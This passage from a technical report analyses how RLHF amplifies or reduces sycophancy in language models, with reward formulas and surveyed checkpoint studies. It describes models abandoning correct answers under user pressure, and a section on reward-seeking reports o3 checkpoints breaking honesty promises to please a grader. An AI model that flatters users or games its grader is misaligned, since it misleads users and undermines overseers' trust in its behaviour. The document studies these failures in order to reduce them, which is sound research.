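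Raters who prefer correction when the user is wrong can still produce a reward that favours sycophancy. Suppose the user is right in 80% of comparisons, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong. A reward model that distinguished the two cases would score correction 0.41 points higher than agreement when the user is wrong, and training at β = 0.1 would reduce agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 0.7%. But raters prefer agreement in 64% of all comparisons, so a reward model that detected agreement but not whether the user was right would score agreement 0.58 points higher in both cases. The same training would then raise agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 99%.

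Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that rewarding valid agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. They recommend balancing preference data to include enough cases that call for correction. In the example, more than two thirds of the comparisons would have to involve mistaken users before the second reward model stopped favouring agreement, and it would then start to penalise agreement with users who are right. Rebalancing therefore works much better if the reward model can also recognise false claims.

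## When more optimisation raises sycophancy and when it lowers it

A reward model can score correction above agreement on most questions but agreement above correction on others. Optimising harder against it will then lower sycophancy on the first group and raise it on the second. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out what determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. Several other groups have measured sycophancy, or something close to it, while increasing optimisation.

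### The covariance rule

Take any measurable property g of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with a mistaken user. Under the exact KL solution, the average of g changes by

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

(Shapira and colleagues use β for what is written here as 1/β.) The covariance is positive when the reference policy's answers with more of the property tend to have a larger e^(r/β). A property therefore spreads only if it is already over-represented among the reference policy's high-reward answers.

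For agreement, let g be 1 when an answer agrees and 0 when it corrects. The rule becomes

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)·(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the reference policy's agreement rate, M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. In the 30% example, with a reward that favours agreement by 0.5 and β = 0.1, M₁ is 148 times M₀. The change comes to 68.5 percentage points, which gives the same 98.5% as the odds rule.

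The factor p(1 − p) protects a confident reference policy under weak pressure, but p is the agreement rate on the prompt that contains the user's claim. A model that always answers the neutral question correctly may still waver once the user has stated a view, and the factor then protects it less.

When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is roughly

p(1 − p)·Δ/β

where Δ is now the reward tilt. With Δ = 0.5 and β = 5, agreement rises by 2.1 points from a start of 30%, and by 0.01 points from a start of 0.1%. Shapira and colleagues extend this to a whole set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average across the set, then sufficiently weak optimisation always leaves the policy more sycophantic than the reference.

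### How the direction can reverse

The tilt settles the direction only at the start. As the pressure 1/β increases, the agreement rate q changes at the rate

q(1 − q)·(average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

with both averages taken under the current policy, not the reference. (Evolutionary biologists know this relation as the Price equation, with fitness in place of reward.) Optimisation also changes which answers the policy gives within each group, so the two averages move, and one can overtake the other.

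Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 98% of corrections score 0 and the other 2%, perhaps the ones with an unusually clear explanation, score 2. The tilt is +0.96. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 51% at β = 1 and peaks at about 60% near β = 0.51. By then the policy gives the excellent corrections so often that its corrections also average a score of 1. As β decreases further, agreement falls back to 30% at β = 0.26 and to 0.1% at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues use a case of this form to show that the tilt can give the wrong direction under strong optimisation. Developers should worry about the opposite reversal, in which a few unusually warm sycophantic answers cause agreement to fall at first and then rise.

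Best-of-N sampling obeys a similar rule. Let U be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If no two answers tie, the average of g changes by

N·Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes negligible for all but the top-ranked answers, so agreement depends on which kind of answer is most common at the very top. In the example with the rare excellent corrections, agreement is 72% with best-of-4, 80% with best-of-16, 41% with best-of-64 and 3% with best-of-256. Someone who had tested only up to best-of-16 would have wrongly expected agreement to stay high at best-of-256.

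### How raters' choices set the tilt

A comparison between two agreeing answers reveals nothing about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a bias statistic on mixed pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer drawn from the reference policy:

B = average of ln[P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) / P(raters prefer the correcting answer)]

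If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the data are unlimited, the reward tilt equals B. In this idealised setting, the tilt depends only on the mixed pairs in which the user is wrong, even though a huge preference dataset may contain very few of them.

B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement, because B averages log-odds, and a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of the time against any correction, while the tenth, perhaps a garbled one, wins 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, yet B is about −0.09. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37% even though B is negative, because the policy drops the garbled answers and keeps the popular ones.

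Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a tilt of −0.07. They also show how large the misfit has to be before this can happen. If the true and predicted preference probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, then

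tilt ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the fitted tilt can fall short of B by at most 0.22. A consistent 60% majority for agreement (B = 0.41) would guarantee a positive tilt, but a 55% majority (B = 0.20) would not.

The paper also conjectures, but doesn't test, that B is larger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that rater necessarily shares the user's misconception.

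### Reward tilt in public reward models

To see how often the tilt is positive, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to support the user's stance in half of them and to put factual accuracy first in the rest. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

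Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It hardly differed between the three reward models, so a bigger reward model did not help within the range of sizes tested.

The figure is approximate and may be too high. A model told to support the user may write in a more encouraging or confident style, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured tilt may reflect a preference for that style. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one printed example asks for the model's favourite colour. Agreement is harmless in both cases, so including such prompts could inflate the share.

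The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy rose with N on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the others. The same reward model had defined the two groups and selected the answers, so a result in this direction was likely. But the test shows that a tilt measured on answers written to specification predicts whether best-of-N will raise or lower sycophancy in another model's spontaneous answers. A version of the Llama model trained further with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, though this single before-and-after comparison doesn't show how sycophancy changed during training.

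Suppose the tilt is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, with every prompt otherwise like the 30% example. The overall rate of sycophancy falls from 30% to 28% at β = 1, and is 35% at β = 0.1. The average changes little, but at β = 0.1 the policy agrees almost always on the first group of prompts and almost never on the second. If the reference policy had agreed 10% of the time, the overall rate at β = 0.1 would be 33%, and if it had agreed 60% of the time, the rate would be 35%. Strong optimisation moves the overall rate towards the share of prompts on which the reward favours sycophancy. The same reward model can therefore make a fairly honest model more sycophantic and a very sycophantic one less so, which may account for some of the disagreement between published results.

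### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They require that on prompts with a false belief, the trained policy agree no more often than the reference policy does. Many policies meet this condition, and the paper looks for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF solution. There is exactly one, and standard RLHF produces it if the reward of every agreeing answer on those prompts is reduced by

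λ = max(0, β·ln(M₁/M₀))

If there are only two answers, λ equals the reward difference Δ. A penalty of 0.5 cancels a reward that favours agreement by 0.5, so the agreement rate stays at 30%. With many differently worded answers, λ depends on β. In the example with the rare excellent corrections, λ is 0.64 at β = 0.5, below the tilt of 0.96. At β = 0.2 it is zero, because optimisation is already reducing agreement at that value.

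The penalty shifts probability between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct them. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group as ordinary RLHF would have set them, so the policy keeps whatever else it has learned from the reward about writing a good correction.

This penalty is designed only to restore the starting rate. A developer who wants less sycophancy can subtract a further amount c, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(−c/β). At β = 0.1, subtracting an extra 0.3 points would lower agreement in the 30% example to 2.1%.

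Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore also gives a version with one λ for all prompts, which keeps average agreement at the reference level. With a single λ, sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The correction needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement, including agreement that a reply only implies by accepting the user's framing. Even if the detector misses only a few agreeing answers, optimisation can greatly increase agreement. Suppose it misses 2% of them, the reward favours agreement by 0.5, and β = 0.1. The missed answers keep their full advantage and become 148 times more probable relative to answers that correct the user. Agreement rises from 30% to 63%, and the detector now misses three quarters of the sycophantic answers.

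The formula penalises agreement only where the user's belief is false, so training also needs a way to identify those prompts. If the penalty of 0.5 also applied to a prompt where the user was right and the reward was otherwise neutral, a policy that agreed 70% of the time before optimisation would agree 1.5% of the time afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N with a simpler penalty, but they leave open whether their own minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

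### Early runs with Anthropic's models

Perez, Ringer and colleagues made one of the first measurements of sycophancy across RLHF training steps in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave models multiple-choice questions from users whose biographies implied a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and counted how often the answer matched that view. The rate was similar from 0 to 1,000 steps of RLHF, but it was higher in larger models.

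The line may be flat because the reward was nearly neutral between the options, or positive on some questions and negative on others. The largest models also matched the user more than 90% of the time on some topics, which makes p(1 − p) small and leaves little room for an increase. The result shows that 1,000 steps of ordinary RLHF didn't remove sycophancy, but not that a reward aimed at removing it would have failed.

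Sharma and colleagues varied the amount of optimisation in two experiments, both using the preference model that had helped to train Claude 2. In the first, they sampled up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the selected responses agreed less often with wrong answers that users suggested, and less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. In the second, they tracked Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. As training went on, it repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback became more slanted towards what the user liked.

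So the same preference model reduced the poem mistakes under best-of-N but failed to prevent their increase under reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction to future work, but I see three possible explanations. The two experiments started from different models, and if Claude 2 started with fewer of these mistakes, the same reward could have increased them. Best-of-32 also moves the policy by at most 2.5 nats, and reinforcement learning may have moved it far enough for the effect to reverse. The third explanation, which the formulas don't cover, is that best-of-N selects answers separately for each prompt, whereas reinforcement learning changes weights that all prompts share. A model rewarded for agreeing in ordinary conversation may therefore also agree more on questions about poems, even if the preference model would have scored a correction higher there.

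The researchers infer that training with a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it from Claude 2. That is reasonable if the training prompts contained enough user mistakes for the preference model to penalise agreement with them.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of a bad reward from that of a bad starting policy. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers for each of 266 misconceptions and selected the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer chosen by the Claude 2 preference model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An idealised selector that always prefers a truthful answer reduced this to about 25%.

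On about half of the hardest misconceptions, then, a truthful answer was available but the preference model ranked a sycophantic one above it. On another quarter, none of the 4,096 answers was truthful, so no truthful answer could have been selected under any reward. A model that produces no correction in 4,096 attempts probably gives one less than 0.1% of the time. The instruction to be sycophantic makes this an extreme case, but selection can only ever choose among answers that the policy sometimes gives. The preference model did reduce sycophancy in this experiment, as expected when sycophancy started so high.

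### Training against an AI judge's rubric

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more recent and better controlled experiment, though the reward came from a language model rather than from people. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on prompts from two human preference datasets. The language model scored the answers against a rubric built around one value, such as supportiveness or social harmony. For each of 20 values, they trained one model on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on one that emphasised its opposite.

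Another model had written the rubrics from a request that didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them still rewarded it. For example, the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then measured how often each model agreed when it should have challenged the user. The table gives the average gap between the paired rubrics.

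| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 |
| 250 | +1.07 |
| 500 | +1.66 |
| 1,000 | +2.95 |

By step 250, the gap was positive for all 20 values. At the end of training, the models trained on emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a model trained under a neutral judge. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 percentage points.

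This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement when the reward contains one, because each pair of runs differed only in the rubric. It is much weaker evidence of how common such rewards are, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched thousands of values for the ones most likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions.

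The effect was also small compared with what the exact formulas predict. The final gap is a difference of 0.125 in the log-odds of agreeing, which at β = 0.1 would need a reward difference of only 0.0125 points. The judges' preferences were probably much stronger than that on some prompts. Presumably 1,000 steps left the small model far from the optimum, and the test questions differed from the training prompts. Sycophancy was still growing at a fairly steady pace when the runs ended, so we can't tell from these results where it would have levelled off.

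### Models that learn to please the grader

So far, this report has treated the policy as a table of probabilities that training reweights. A capable model might instead learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through behaviour that its designers didn't intend. A model that agrees with users out of habit, because raters liked agreement, is reward hacking without any concept of reward, whereas a reward-seeking model might correct a user's mistake because it expects the grader to check the facts.

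These two motives are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers or users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the difference between the copies' behaviour matches the difference in the grader's described preferences, the model is following the grader. As a check, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each had learned to please.

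They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
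| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training.

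None of these tasks involved a user with a false belief, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. The late checkpoints were in some respects the opposite of sycophantic, since they sided with the grader against users. But the finding matters for sycophancy if training on people's preferences produces the same tendency. A model that believed its grader favoured agreement would agree, even on topics its training never covered. Penalising sycophantic answers might then teach it only that this grader penalises them, and low sycophancy on a test would be weak evidence of how the model would behave when it expected a different grader or none. The 9% in the table is more hopeful, because the late checkpoint was very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

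The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the Olmo result does rule out the idea that all such training produces a reward-seeker.

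Researchers have only begun to study quantitatively why one training run would produce this trait and another would not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several training pipelines. A method like this could help show whether a rise in agreement came from the reward on prompts with mistaken users or spilled over from other prompts, which the experiments on Claude 2 could not determine.

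*Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training favours reward-seeking. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. The diversity required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity. Diversity probably favours reward-seeking because working out what the grader wants is rewarded on every task, while a habit suited to one task isn't rewarded on the others. Agreeing with the user could spread in the same way if raters on many topics shared a mild taste for it, because agreeing requires no knowledge of the topic.

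## How sycophantic models are before preference training

A tight KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference policy, so how much sycophancy RLHF can remove depends partly on how sycophantic the model is before preference training. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how sycophantic models are at that stage.

### The early dispute

On Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, models that had only learned to predict text agreed with the user about as often as models trained with RLHF. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM models the same kind of question in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion- to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10% at 540 billion. Larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's biography. Instruction tuning, a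 form of SFT, raised agreement by 26% in the smallest model. The researchers suggest that the instruction data didn't teach models to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions.

A blogger then reran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models, which had only been pretrained. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Outsiders couldn't compare the companies' training data, so the dispute remained unresolved until developers began releasing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training.

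### Three tests at every stage

Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on checkpoints from three open model families: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). In the first test, SycEval, a user disputes a correct answer to a math or medical question, sometimes with an invented citation, and the score is the share of disputes that end in a wrong answer. The second uses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, where a score of 50% is neutral, and the third is ELEPHANT, a personal-advice benchmark. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

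| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
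| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points.

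The 92% figure understates the effect on opinions because it is measured from zero, while 50% is neutral on this test. DPO raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%, which nearly halved how often the model disagreed with the user.

The largest increase after SFT came in Olmo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points. These rewards come mainly from checking answers, so raters' preference for agreement probably didn't directly cause the increase. This stage also had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held the model to its earlier rate of agreement. The corresponding stage added only 1.5 points for Tülu 3.

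The ELEPHANT averages combine changes in opposite directions. On prompts from a forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that reassured the writer from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the share that accepted the writer's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. Base models already accepted the framing in 80–86% of replies to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 63% for human advisers. Models may therefore learn to do this more from ordinary text than from raters.

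The base scores are the least reliable part of the table. On ELEPHANT, a judge found only 15–48% of the base models' responses coherent and relevant. In SycEval, the prompt for a base model's reply to an objection ends with "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer should change.

To look for a cause of sycophancy in the training data, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and scored samples of the data along it. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. This at best suggests that SFT data is the cause, because adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations hardly raised sycophancy in its open-ended replies. The preferred answers also scored higher than the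 rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data favoured agreement by this measure.

Sycophancy found at the SFT stage could still come from human preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned to please raters, the open models could have learned the same behavior from their answers, without training on any preference comparisons.

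### When preference data come from two models

In a different test, the preference stage accounted for much more of OLMo 3's sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same in the final stage.

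The researchers traced the increase to the way Olmo 3's developers had built the preference data. In nearly half of the pairs, nobody judged the answers at all. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as likely to give way to an objection. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

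r(y) = ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]

where p_C and p_R are the two models' probabilities of giving answer y. Training on this reward favours whatever C does more often than R, whether or not anyone wanted it. Using only these pairs, the researchers got a model that gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it gave way 0.6% of the time.

The model became much more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, but reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a stance in the prompt. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. Reward tilt measured on such pairs would probably have favoured correction, so tilt measured on one kind of prompt may be a poor guide to tilt on another. Filtering out the 60,000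 pairs that looked most responsible for the problem didn't help.

Tülu 3's developers built its preference data by having a judge choose between answers from many models, and its sycophancy rate fell slightly at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues remade that data with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to more than double its SFT level. The preference stage can therefore add a lot of sycophancy or none, depending on which models wrote the answers. In these experiments, the added sycophancy did not come from people preferring agreement.

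On SycEval, the rise at the same stage of the same model was much smaller, from 60.5% to 63.8%. It was also smaller in log-odds, at 0.14 compared with 1.2 on Blank and colleagues' test, so a lack of room to grow doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that users in SycEval always name a wrong answer and sometimes argue for it, whereas the 11 objections in Blank and colleagues' test only reject the model's answer.

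### How far a claim moves a model

A model changes its answer when a claim moves it further than the lead its own answer had. The share of changed answers, often called the flip rate, mixes these two quantities, so Yao and colleagues measured them separately. For a multiple-choice question they computed

lead = ln p(model's own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

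Suppose a base model gives the right option a probability of 60% and the wrong option suggested by the user 10%, a lead of 1.8 in natural log probability. If the user's suggestion shifts this difference by 2 toward the wrong option, the model changes its answer. If post-training raises the first probability to 95% and lowers the second to 1%, the lead grows to 4.6, and the same shift no longer changes the answer. Judged by its flip rate, the model would seem less sycophantic, although it gives the user's claim as much weight as before.

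The analysis covered 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty, but changed accuracy much less. When the user's view came before the question, released models changed fewer correct answers than their base models did, mainly because their leads were larger.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models also gave some sources more weight than others, for example a professor more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten such rankings in base and released models on four datasets, and the order matched in 196 of 200 cases.

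Much of this deference may be priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. In base models, the user's opinion had an effect only about one unit of log-odds larger than this bare mention. In three of the released lineages, the effects of the professor's and the user's claims rose to two to four units above that of a bare mention, while the Llama 3.1 models stayed close to their base.

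### Giving way in conversation

When the user objected after the model had answered, however, with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. They almost never changed them on the fifth of questions where the correct answer's lead was largest. Released models changed more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. OLMo 2's base model is missing from this comparison because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

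SFT alone was enough to produce sycophancy. Tülu 3 gave in to users most often after SFT and less often after DPO, whereas OLMo 2 gave in more often after every stage. So preference training can raise or lower the rate of sycophancy even when the behaviour began earlier.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", released models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. Qwen2.5's released model was an exception, switching on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Base models sometimes switched too. Llama 3.1's did so about half the time, however firm its answer was.

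Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from post-training. Their claim about deference conflicts with the results of Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who tested many of the same models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They inserted misleading cues into prompts, including a user's guess, mislabelled examples and a fake earlier answer. Four of five base models gave in to the cues on only 0.2–4% as many questions as their released versions did. In OLMo 2, the base model gave in on 5.3% of the questions it could answer, compared with 57.7% after SFT.

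Separating lead from push doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because base models changed their answers readily on one set of prompts and hardly at all on the other. The studies used different cues and wording, which may explain the difference. Both studies found that a user's explicit suggestion leaves some trace in base models. Gupta and colleagues detected it in the activations, but most of their other cues left almost no trace there.

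Gupta and colleagues found one exception, Qwen2.5, whose base model gave in even more often than its released version. Qwen2.5's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether this was the cause, but the practice means that a "base" model may already have learned from assistants.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal directions for character traits form within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining and can still steer the finished model. It isn't surprising that a model can represent flattery this early, since people write about flatterers, but this doesn't show that the model flatters anyone.

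### What 741 checkpoints show

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Each test begins with a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. It is important to subtract the rate of abandoned verdicts after neutral remarks from the rate after disagreement, because one OLMo 3 checkpoint abandoned 46% of verdicts after the neutral remark alone.

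In most lineages, the models already gave in to users before post-training, but this behavior appeared at different times. In OLMo 3, the extra probability that the model would abandon a verdict when the user disagreed rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, just after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. K2-Horizon gave in from its first available checkpoint. In Apertus, the effect stayed low until SFT, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. From base to final model, the effect changed by a median of 11 points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

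This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models keep their answers, but the tasks differ in two ways. Yao and colleagues test the model's own correct answers. Huang and Cai assign the model each verdict in turn, so one of the two is always a verdict it was less inclined to give, and it may take little pressure to make the model abandon that one. Their questions also have only two possible answers, so even "Are you sure?" suggests the other one. Yao and colleagues found that their base models kept their answers less reliably on the one dataset with two options.

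Huang and Cai also asked whether a released model gives way on the same questions as its earlier checkpoints. After accounting for verdicts that change without pressure, they measured how much of the remaining prediction error could be removed by using an earlier checkpoint's results. Using the base model's results typically removed about 3%. For the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, using the SFT checkpoint's results removed 39–89%, and using the preference-trained checkpoint's removed nearly all of the error in most cases. Two models with the same base can therefore differ greatly on the same question. When the user disagreed about the peanuts, the probability of changing the verdict rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

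### The reference policy as an intervention

Because SFT checkpoints differ so much, the choice of reference affects how sycophantic the trained model becomes. The table applies the odds rule to two reference policies, which agree with mistaken users 5% and 60% of the time.

| Reference agrees | β | Reward favours correction by 0.5 | Reward favours agreement by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
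| 60% | 1 | 47.6% | 71.2% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.04% | 88.7% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 1.0% | 99.6% |

With the tight penalty (β = 1), the reference model affects sycophancy more than the reward does. A policy trained from the more sycophantic reference still agrees almost half the time when the reward favours correction. One trained from the less sycophantic reference agrees only 8% of the time, even when the reward favours agreement. With the loose penalty, the outcome depends on whether the reward favours agreement or correction. A developer who tightens the penalty to stop preference training from adding sycophancy therefore also preserves the sycophancy already present after SFT.

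Changing the reference is equivalent to changing the reward. For two reference policies A and B,

r(y) − β·ln[π(y)/π_B(y)] = r(y) + β·ln[π_B(y)/π_A(y)] − β·ln[π(y)/π_A(y)]

The left side is what the training objective averages when B is the reference. The right side uses A as the reference and adds a reward for every answer that B gives more often than A. Replacing a reference that agrees 60% of the time with one that agrees 5% of the time adds 3.35·β to the reward for correcting relative to agreeing. This is 3.35 points at β = 1 and about a third of a point at β = 0.1, and it would be negligible at DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001.

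Blank and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3 give a more realistic case. Suppose a developer continues training from the DPO checkpoint, which gives way to 32% of objections, with a reward that is neutral about giving way. If the DPO checkpoint is also the reference, the best policy still gives way 32% of the time. If the SFT checkpoint is the reference, it gives way 12% of the time for any β above zero. But the KL penalty would then also pull everything else the model had learned from DPO back towards the SFT checkpoint, except where the reward opposed it.

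A base model would also be a poor reference, even if it stuck to its answers, because the KL penalty would pull the assistant back towards merely continuing text. An SFT model that already corrects users would be better. Developers could make one by changing the SFT data or by adding a round of fine-tuning, such as the one Wei and colleagues propose.

The KL penalty also acts only on the prompts that appear in training. DPO has a built-in pull towards its reference model, but OLMo 3's rate of giving way to users still rose from 12% to 32%. Only 4% of the preference examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 of those. Training on other prompts changed the shared weights, and with so few examples of users objecting, the penalty barely measured how far the model's responses to objections had drifted. To preserve the firmness of a reference model, developers would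 need to include conversations in which users push back.

None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train the same model against two different references. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and Cai's tests of five OLMo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Using the base model to predict where the trained model would give way removed 33–94% of the remaining error, compared with a typical 3% in other lineages. Reinforcement learning can evidently leave much of a model's starting pattern intact, although these runs don't show how much a KL penalty would contribute to that.

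## Arguments that human feedback can never remove sycophancy

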